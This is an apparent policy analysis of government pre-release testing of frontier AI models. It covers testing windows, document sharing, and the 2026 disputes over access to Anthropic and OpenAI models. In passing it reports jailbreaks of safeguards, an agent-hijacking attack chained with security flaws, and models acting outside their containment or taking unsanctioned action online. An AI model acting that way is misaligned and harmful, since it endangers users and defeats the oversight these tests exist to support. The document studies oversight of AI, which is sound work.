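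Official accounts can also be vague about time. When the two institutes first tested a model together, in 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described only "a limited period of pre-deployment access". Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

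Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that the further experiments it needed would take too long. It received one checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

Testers have had longer to work on safeguards. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers and continued to give them newer ones, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Testers who work on several versions of the same classifiers can build on their earlier attacks, even if they get each new model only a week before launch.

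### The American limit of thirty days

Executive Order 14409 provides for government access of "up to 30 days", according to the text in the Federal Register. The order sets no minimum, so a company that allowed two days would be within the terms.

Under the order, the thirty days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may happen before public release. If partners got the model two weeks before the public, the government could have first seen it 44 days before the public did. Many news reports incorrectly describe the thirty days as ending with public release.

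The limit was much longer in earlier drafts. In May 2026, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported leaked accounts of a draft with a 90-day period before public launch. An outline seen by the news site Nextgov/FCW also had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Technology companies wanted 14 days, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*, which calls the final figure a compromise, though it is much closer to what the companies wanted.

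Trump had shelved the order less than two weeks before he signed it. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an article carried by the University of Georgia, reports that senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. It says officials made few substantive changes apart from shortening the review. The cut from 90 days to 30 may be slightly smaller than it looks if the draft's 90 days ran to public launch. But reporters described the final order's 30 days in the same loose way, so both periods may have had the same end point.

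Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that the unpublished framework for carrying out the order excludes open models. A review before release would be especially useful for these models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

During the thirty days, the framework also limits access by "employees" to the model, which is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios does not specify whose employees these are. If they are the government's, the rule is an ordinary precaution against leaks. If they are the developer's, it would also restrict internal use during the review, which would partly achieve what annawang proposes.

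Companies have wanted to know early whether a model in development will count as covered, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company that found out two weeks before its planned launch would have to delay the launch or give the government less than half the maximum time. These terms don't govern CAISI's own agreements, which may set longer or shorter windows.

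### A model that is still changing

Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers may examine a version that is never released. AISI spent a week testing an "early snapshot" of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2024 it tested a "near-final" model, according to Anthropic's account quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card, the company's own published evaluations use the final snapshots unless otherwise noted, while outside evaluators test "different iterations of the model".

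Changes made after testing can make a model safer or more dangerous. More training may improve its hacking ability, in which case the test results understate the danger. The developer may also strengthen the safeguards, as OpenAI did after AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and a jailbreak that worked in the test may then fail.

A longer testing window gives developers more time to change the model before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the released one. Some changes now take less time than the tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its successor 6.1 already existed and could largely be trained within a week, according to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*.

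In *Early lessons* (2024), the AI Security Institute said it was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar enough to the model the developer would eventually deploy. It said that how to define "similar" was an open scientific question. The kind of fingerprint annawang suggests can prove that two versions are identical, but changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't show how much has changed. To find that out, testers would have to repeat some of their tests on the final version.

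At the August briefings on the American framework, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Results from later testing would apply more directly to the released product, but developers would have less time to fix any problems found.

### Ten days and thirty days compared

*Early lessons* also divides AISI's tests into three tiers, in which worrying results at one tier trigger the next:

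- **Light tests** are automated. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- **Standard tests** add work by hand, such as tailoring instructions to the model and devising new attacks. They take one to two weeks.
- **Elevated tests** include full attacks by specialists and sometimes human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. They take several weeks.

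These figures make it possible to estimate which tests fit into a window. Suppose the light tests take three days, the standard tests ten and the elevated tests twenty-one. Suppose also that set-up takes one day, checking takes two days per tier and the report takes one day, and that the testers work every day and finish one tier before starting the next. The times for set-up, checking and reporting are guesses, chosen so that the light tier takes a week in total, the low end of AISI's range.

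| Days spent on | Ten-day window | Thirty-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 1 | 1 |
| Light tests | 3 | 3 |
| Standard tests | 0 | 10 |
| Elevated tests | 0 | 0 |
| Checking | 2 | 4 |
| Reporting | 1 | 1 |
| Left over | 3 | 11 |

Thirty days is too short for the elevated tests, and ten days is too short for the standard tests as well. Even if testers cut the standard tests to a week and ran no light tests first, set-up, checking and reporting would bring the total to eleven days.

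Only the automated testing fits in the ten-day window, and AISI cautions against drawing strong claims from that alone. If testers find something alarming in the light tests, they can report it but don't have time to confirm it or rule it out. On these assumptions, the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 would not cover even the light tier, so it would have had to run fewer tests or spend less time checking them.

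If every tier started on the first day, the elevated tests would finish on day 25 of 30, leaving the developer five days to respond. This would take more staff, and some of them would spend weeks on models that a few days of automated testing might have cleared.

AISI also saves time by designing its experiments and drafting its reports before it receives a model, so that tests can start at once. Its tiers date from 2024, and better automation has probably shortened some of the work since then. Other tests now take longer because newer models can work on a task for longer. GPT-6 Astra typically needed most of two days to solve Zero Energy. If a fault spoils such a run near the end of a short window, there may be no time to repeat it.

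### The argument over length

A longer window requires more money and staff time from the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to oversee the testing, and that a long evaluation can delay a release. The developer may also lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. A month would be hard to justify for a small update to a model that testers already know well.

However, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. More time also benefits developers by helping evaluators correct false alarms that could hold back a safe product.

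The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. That is about 28 calendar days, almost as long as the American maximum. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also says that substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days. Extra staff could make up for only some of the lost time, because hiring more scientists can't much shorten a study in which volunteers work through a long task.

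The developers' case is strongest if the model goes unused during government testing, and weaker if company staff are already using it, because outside testing could then run alongside that use without delaying the launch. Testers could measure dangerous abilities on an early version, then spend the final week repeating key tests and attacking the finished safeguards.

Earlier access would give outsiders more advance knowledge of a company's plans, which is a commercial risk. AISI already guards against this by restricting each test to a named list of staff and using separate code names for the developer and the exercise.

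## What documents and staff contact come with the model

Testers can accomplish more in a short testing period if they know what the developer has already found. The developer's results can save them from repeating a week of work, and a description of its filters can show them where to attack.

A developer could share three kinds of document. Documents about the model include its test results and draft system card. Documents about the safeguards cover how the filters and monitors work, where they have failed and what internal tools staff use to check them. Governance records show how the company reached its decisions, and include the internal risk assessment sent to executives, their sign-off and anything an internal audit later found wrong.

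Suppose a model can guide a novice through most of a dangerous virus experiment. Papers about the model would give its score on that task. Papers about the safeguards might show that the filter misses requests for this help when they are written in a simple cipher. Governance records might show that the safety team asked for another month to repair the filter and an executive refused. With enough time, testers could find the score and the filter's flaw themselves, but no test of the model would reveal the executive's refusal.

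### Papers about the safeguards

The evidence is strongest for these documents. It includes the AI Security Institute's acknowledgment that it saw non-public tools and safeguard details, and the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 12 September 2025.

Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI details of its safeguard architecture, its documented vulnerabilities, "safeguards reports" and its detailed content policy. The policy included specific requests that Anthropic prohibits and the criteria for judging answers, so testers knew what would count as a breach. Anthropic did not describe the safeguards reports, which could be technical summaries or could be close to governance records, containing a judgment on whether the protections were good enough for release.

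For its work on biological misuse, AISI received OpenAI's internal policy guidance on the subject and details of how the safeguards were designed, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, AI models that watch for misuse. That reasoning can help a tester work out why a monitor stopped one request and let a similar one through.

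OpenAI did not name any documents it gave to CAISI. It said early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, helped CAISI's staff understand the system's architecture. The staff may have learned about the architecture by using the product.

Sharing these papers changes what a test measures. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the design details or the monitors' reasoning, and that it also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts for the test. A jailbreak found under those conditions proves that a weakness exists, but doesn't show how likely a criminal is to find it. The weakness is still worth fixing, because design details can leak and criminals can search for longer than a week.

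These accounts cover two companies in 2025, before NIST announced that it had renegotiated the American agreements. There is no comparable public evidence for Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

### Papers about the model

The best evidence that the institutes receive a developer's own test results is one sentence near the end of the Claude Opus 4 system card, where Anthropic wrote that they "will also receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report". Both institutes tested the model before its release in May 2025.

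Anthropic tested many snapshots of the model during training, and some were better at biology while others were better at hacking or working autonomously. The capabilities report included the scores from every snapshot, whereas the public system card mostly covers the released model. A tester who had examined only one snapshot could learn from the report whether another had been more dangerous.

Anthropic also used the report to decide how much protection the model needed. The company's Frontier Red Team wrote it, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, received both the report and the criticism, then made the decision. The report therefore counts as an internal risk assessment, at least of what the model could do.

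Anthropic promised the institutes the report but did not mention the criticism or any record of the decision. The promise was in the future tense, which suggests that the institutes did not yet have the report when Anthropic finished the system card, so it probably came too late to guide their tests. No one has publicly confirmed that they received it.

Charnock and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much a developer discloses about its internal tests, and a minimally redacted capabilities report would come near the top. At the lowest level, the developer gives only assurances about the tests. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's. At the middle level, the developer adds its methods and sample sizes. At the highest, it hands over full reports and transcripts, which outsiders can use to check whether a low score reflects the model's limits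 or poor testing.

Charnock and colleagues warn that full disclosure also has risks, because transcripts can contain hazardous details, such as information about specific pathogens. They suggest redacting sensitive passages that are not central to the results and sharing the most dangerous reports only with evaluators that have strong security.

The scheme covers four types of information: training data, how the developer sets up the model for use, internal tests, and safety measures. It does not cover governance records, so an evaluator could have the highest level of disclosure in every category and still not know who approved the release or who objected to it.

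There is no public evidence that either institute has received a draft system card or a breakdown of a model's training data.

### Records of the company's decisions

Apart from the promised capabilities report, there is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has received an internal risk assessment, a sign-off record or an audit finding.

This silence doesn't prove that developers shared nothing, since the testing agreements are unpublished and some of the work may be classified. NIST's statement that CAISI's agreements "support information-sharing" is also weak evidence of what was shared, because a company could do that by sending a table of test scores. It is safest to credit an institute with receiving a document only when someone has named the document and reported that it was delivered, not just promised.

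Members of Congress have also had trouble finding out what the government received. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic about its security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether it had told any government body about cases where its internal models acted outside the closed environments meant to contain them.

The British government has asked about a developer's internal policies at least once. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces the answers the company sent in October 2023, shortly before AISI opened, on nine areas including security and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Governance records would help show whether a company behaved as it said it intended to in such answers.

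Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test of what governments see, because there are fuller versions than the published ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each one must explain the dangers Anthropic considered, the evidence, the protections in place and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. These reports are more relevant to a supervisor than a list of test scores.

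The public versions are redacted in places. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits in the August edition that its monitoring misses some use of AI agents and can easily be disabled. Anthropic describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

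Under its policy, Anthropic gives the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Outside reviewers get a version with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. The policy does not list any government among the recipients.

There is also no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has seen an unredacted risk report by another route, though METR has. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic (2025) made all the redacted text available to its own technical staff and to METR. METR (2025) also received a draft of the company's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR again had an unredacted copy for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6.

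Documents and staff contact allow an outsider to judge a company's reasoning as well as its model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The evaluators had seen non-public material from Anthropic. A government tester with access only to the model could measure how well it does research, but could not check the argument that executives relied on.

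Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are serious enough to stop a reader from properly judging the conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

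Anthropic's reason for hiding the weaknesses in its monitoring justifies keeping them off the internet, but not withholding them from government testers who already handle classified information. AISI might qualify as an outside reviewer, since the policy calls for reviewers with expertise in dangerous capabilities, an incentive to be candid and no financial interest in the company. But reviewers must also be free to publish their views, which could be awkward for a department that has a partnership with Anthropic.

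Under Anthropic's policy, staff also submit criticism of draft risk reports, the board gets quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. The policy does not provide for giving any of the resulting records to a government.

### Engineers and risk staff

The institutes have had a lot of contact with the developers' engineers. From May to August 2025, AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. Anthropic had daily channels of communication with both institutes during critical phases and held frequent technical discussions with them.

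Help from the developer's engineers makes the tests better. If a model suddenly stops answering, an engineer can tell the testers whether it refused or a server failed. Testers with a week to finish may not have time to work that out alone.

Risk staff, whose job is to assess, challenge or audit risk, can explain which warnings reached executives and how those warnings were handled. To get candid answers, an institute would need to choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager in the room. The employees would need to know that they could not lose their jobs over their answers. There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has held interviews like this. METR's interviews with Anthropic's employees went further than anything on record for the institutes, but they took place because Anthropic had asked for the review.

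Engineers may mention useful things in passing, such as a colleague's doubts about the launch date. But an institute can't rely on that, and the engineers answer to managers who may want the launch to go ahead. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer appoint one liaison to coordinate an evaluation. This would save staff time, but testers who dealt mainly with a liaison would have fewer chances to hear about disagreements inside the company.

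Anthropic employees can report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Internal reports go to executives and, if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, to a board member. These rules help employees who decide to speak up, but they don't give AISI a right to ask questions.

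### Where the findings go

Developers get feedback from the tests. When CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in 2024, NIST said it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The US and UK institutes shared their findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic before the model's release that October, according to NIST.

In 2025, AISI's tests produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports for OpenAI, which responded by changing its products, fixing how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. Government testers also found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards that year. Anthropic redesigned part of them because blocking only that method would not have stopped similar attacks.

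CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its staff then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following someone else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

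Developers may also get the raw records of a test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic had not yet finished reviewing AISI's transcripts from the July hacking tests. Developers can thus study the government's work in detail, although they choose which of their own records the government sees.

Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, but NIST has not said who in government receives the full results or whether a developer can limit who sees them.

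The institutes used to publish more of their joint work. They released technical reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that they tested o1 before its release in December 2024. UK AISI has continued to publish work on individual models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is its first public analysis of trends from two years of testing.

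For the 2025 safeguard work, NIST referred readers to blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the most detailed public accounts of the results came from the companies being tested. OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become much stronger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That summary may be accurate, but a company has an incentive to pass on the favourable part of an assessment. Without CAISI's own report, readers can't tell what it tested or what reservations it had.

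### Anthropic's commitments of June 2026

That post, published on 30 June 2026 as Anthropic prepared to restore access to Claude Fable 5, also contains four commitments to the US government. They are more specific than anything NIST has published about its agreements.

| Commitment | What Anthropic undertakes to provide |
|---|---|
| Access before release | Expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, with technical staff to work beside government evaluators |
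| Information about safeguards | Notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, new safeguards to test, and threat intelligence reports before publication |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, computing power for government testing, and help from its safety and red-teaming experts |
| A common industry standard | Evaluations, tools and best practices for a voluntary standard that would apply to all frontier developers |

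None of these commitments mentions internal risk assessments, sign-offs or audit findings. The commitment on safeguards comes closest. Anthropic has agreed to investigate any serious jailbreak it discovers, notify the government and share any new safeguard it builds, but it has not agreed to hand over the investigation file, which might show that an employee had warned about the same weakness months earlier.

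Anthropic intends to publish the threat intelligence reports anyway, so the government gets them sooner than the public but not necessarily in more detail. Anthropic will also take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 sets up. Its participation should help the government learn about software flaws, but it has little to do with how the company decides to release a model.

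Anthropic promises technical staff for the testing period. The joint research teams might also bring officials into contact with its safety experts, but those teams would work on shared research priorities. Nothing in the commitments lets the government choose an employee to question about a decision.

Several terms are also unclear. Early access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but Anthropic does not specify who decides whether a model meets that standard. The access goes to "designated government partners", which could mean CAISI, an intelligence agency or both. AISI is not part of these commitments. Anthropic says the commitments combine existing work with new proposals but does not say which are new, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained.

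The proposed industry standard could eventually cover internal records, because its content is still undecided. The government could ask developers to include their risk assessments and the names of those who approved a release. Anthropic wants regulation to make such rules binding on every frontier developer. Until that happens, the standard would be voluntary, and a company could refuse to share those records.

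## What happens when access is refused, redirected or demanded

A developer that signs a voluntary agreement can stop cooperating at any time. The government keeps every power it had before, including some it can use to take a product off the market. In 2026 a developer and the US government each used the freedom that these agreements leave them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
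| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order |
| Late June | The White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | Request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls | Conditional, since it can reimpose them |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first | No duty to give access |
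| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants US testers to go before AISI | Request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has changed its mind | Request withdrawn |

### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in software. Both governments had already tested the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

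At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring every foreign national from both models. The ban covered those living in the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and under US law a transfer can count as an export even within the country. Read literally, the directive also covered AISI's British staff, and the institute's agreement with Anthropic could not have exempted them.

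According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that these findings convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks were coming soon. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models.

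Anthropic replied that the Amazon method had revealed no unusual abilities. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release one. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the outcome, but CyberScoop also describes the abilities in the Amazon report as well short of cutting-edge.

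The government's action has a better justification than the Amazon report alone. A narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a broad one, and officials may not want to wait for proof when a model is this good at hacking. But a ban based on nationality was a poor remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The shutdown removed that risk only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality.

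Two weeks of talks followed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later his department lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

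In a letter described by Sobhan, Lutnick wrote that the department had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

Anthropic published its commitments on early access for government testers the same day. It presented them as a continuation of earlier work and new proposals of its own, which may be accurate. But it made them while the government was deciding whether Anthropic could sell its best model, and Lutnick's letter made continued sales depend partly on cooperation. Anthropic would find it hard to withdraw from that kind of arrangement, even though the testing agreement still allows it to.

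The directive came ten days after Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. The two are legally compatible because the disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under that section of the order, and the Commerce Department relied on its export powers. Even so, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes Lutnick as writing afterwards that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". If a company needs that approval to sell its model, it is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

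Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that the directive fell short of this. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, made a similar complaint. He wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

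### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

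The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of the model's ability. A source told Axios that the model was "Mythos-like" and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 and Mythos "on par", according to Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, so he spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June.

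OpenAI agreed to let officials choose its first customers. Altman told employees that the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model", and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI could legally have refused, since no statute or published agreement required it to accept, but the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor to withdraw its two best models.

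OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* concludes that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". But OpenAI probably had motives besides fear, because Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release before the action against Anthropic and had let them preview the model's abilities.

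Government influence over customer lists continued after June. In July CNBC reported that the companies would need explicit government approval for the partners who get their restricted hacking models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied this, saying the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's own account of approving Fable 5.

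### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic had worked closely with AISI until the summer. In April it gave AISI the original Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack on which AISI later tested GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI's staff also had access to Mythos 5 in late July, when they ran the tests in which the model took unsanctioned action on the internet.

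On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times broke the story and described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's finding that comparable US organisations did get access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has since acknowledged the lack of access, so that fact no longer depends on anonymous sources.

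Anthropic did not explain the decision at the time. In its launch announcement, which Stan quotes, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. This suggests that Anthropic had agreed the limit with the US government. AISI had recently published an unflattering account of Mythos 5's behaviour, but no report has linked this to the refusal.

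Anthropic remained open to some outside testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, though it still had no access to the newer model. On 9 September Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside group that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

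AISI still had some access, because the public Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards. From launch day, its staff could try to break those safeguards like any other customer. But they could not easily measure what the model could do without the safeguards, and Anthropic would receive their findings only after the product was in use.

The refusal did not break any published promise, because Anthropic's memorandum with the British government contains nothing about model access. The government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, ahead of its release.

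In private, however, officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to the Financial Times. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the American institute's testing of Mythos 5.1 did not fully make up for the loss. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that testing should be compulsory.

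### American testers first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 25 September a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

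The senior official gave two reasons. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and the developers were "American companies". The security reason makes sense for a general release, because a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous if attackers get it before defenders have fixed those flaws. It is less convincing for AISI, whose named testers work under secrecy and report their findings to the developer. Each additional institution with access does add a chance of a leak, which is a reason to check AISI's security, but delaying AISI's access does not improve that security.

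The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in about the first week of September seems to contradict that, but there are several ways in which both could be true:

- American testers may have finished with GPT-6 Astra first. The request concerned the order of testing, so AISI could then have had its turn before the public release.
- The White House may have made its request to OpenAI after AISI's test, and the official may have exaggerated how long the policy had existed.
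- Officials may have applied the policy to Anthropic's models earlier or more strictly than to OpenAI's.

Nobody has published the request, so it isn't possible to choose between these. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, dates it to September and says it prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model on 1 September, so either the request came earlier or something else explains the refusal.

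It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. By the time Politico published its story, it was too late to test these models before launch, and the companies could still withhold only a version with fewer safeguards.

The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that AISI could again have unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal is therefore mainly one newspaper's account. AISI's work on GPT-6.2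 Astra in November, before that model's release, supports the account at least for OpenAI.

Butcher calls the original instruction an order and a ban, while Politico and Reuters call it a request. "Request" fits the evidence better, since no report cites a statute or a penalty. The difference may have mattered little to the companies. Both had seen in June what the Commerce Department could do, and Anthropic was selling Fable and Mythos under a letter that allowed the department to restrict them again.

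Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called the Mythos 5.1 refusal "just the start of what is to come". He argued that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The quick reversal counts against his forecast, but AISI regained access only after a minister lobbied a foreign government, which supports his reasoning. Washington is not a party to any of the British memoranda, yet its objection may prevent a developer from sharing a model with AISI even when the developer wants to.

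### The American testers and the White House

CAISI can deal with developers without going through a foreign government, but it has become so close to its own government that this is a difficulty. The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on anonymous sources but fits earlier reporting. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce Department official had said that around April Lutnick invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre.

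Those two men run the offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office also asked developers to make AISI wait. If the reports are correct, the officials who negotiate over releases also help manage the scientists who measure how dangerous the models are.

Officials could tone down the scientists' findings to please the tech industry, as some critics fear, or play them up to justify a restriction they already want. CAISI faced this risk in the June dispute, when it tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards while its parent department was negotiating with the company over them. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a result, then or since.

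CAISI has stopped publishing its results, so other scientists cannot check them. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reported on 10 June that the White House had ordered this on national security grounds. If that is right, CAISI stopped because of the administration's order, not because of a secrecy term in the developers' agreements.

Some results should stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, but that does not require withholding whole reports. AISI published how often OpenAI's models broke into its Zero Energy network, what the attempts cost and what was wrong with the test, and none of this would help an attacker much. The Associated Press draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

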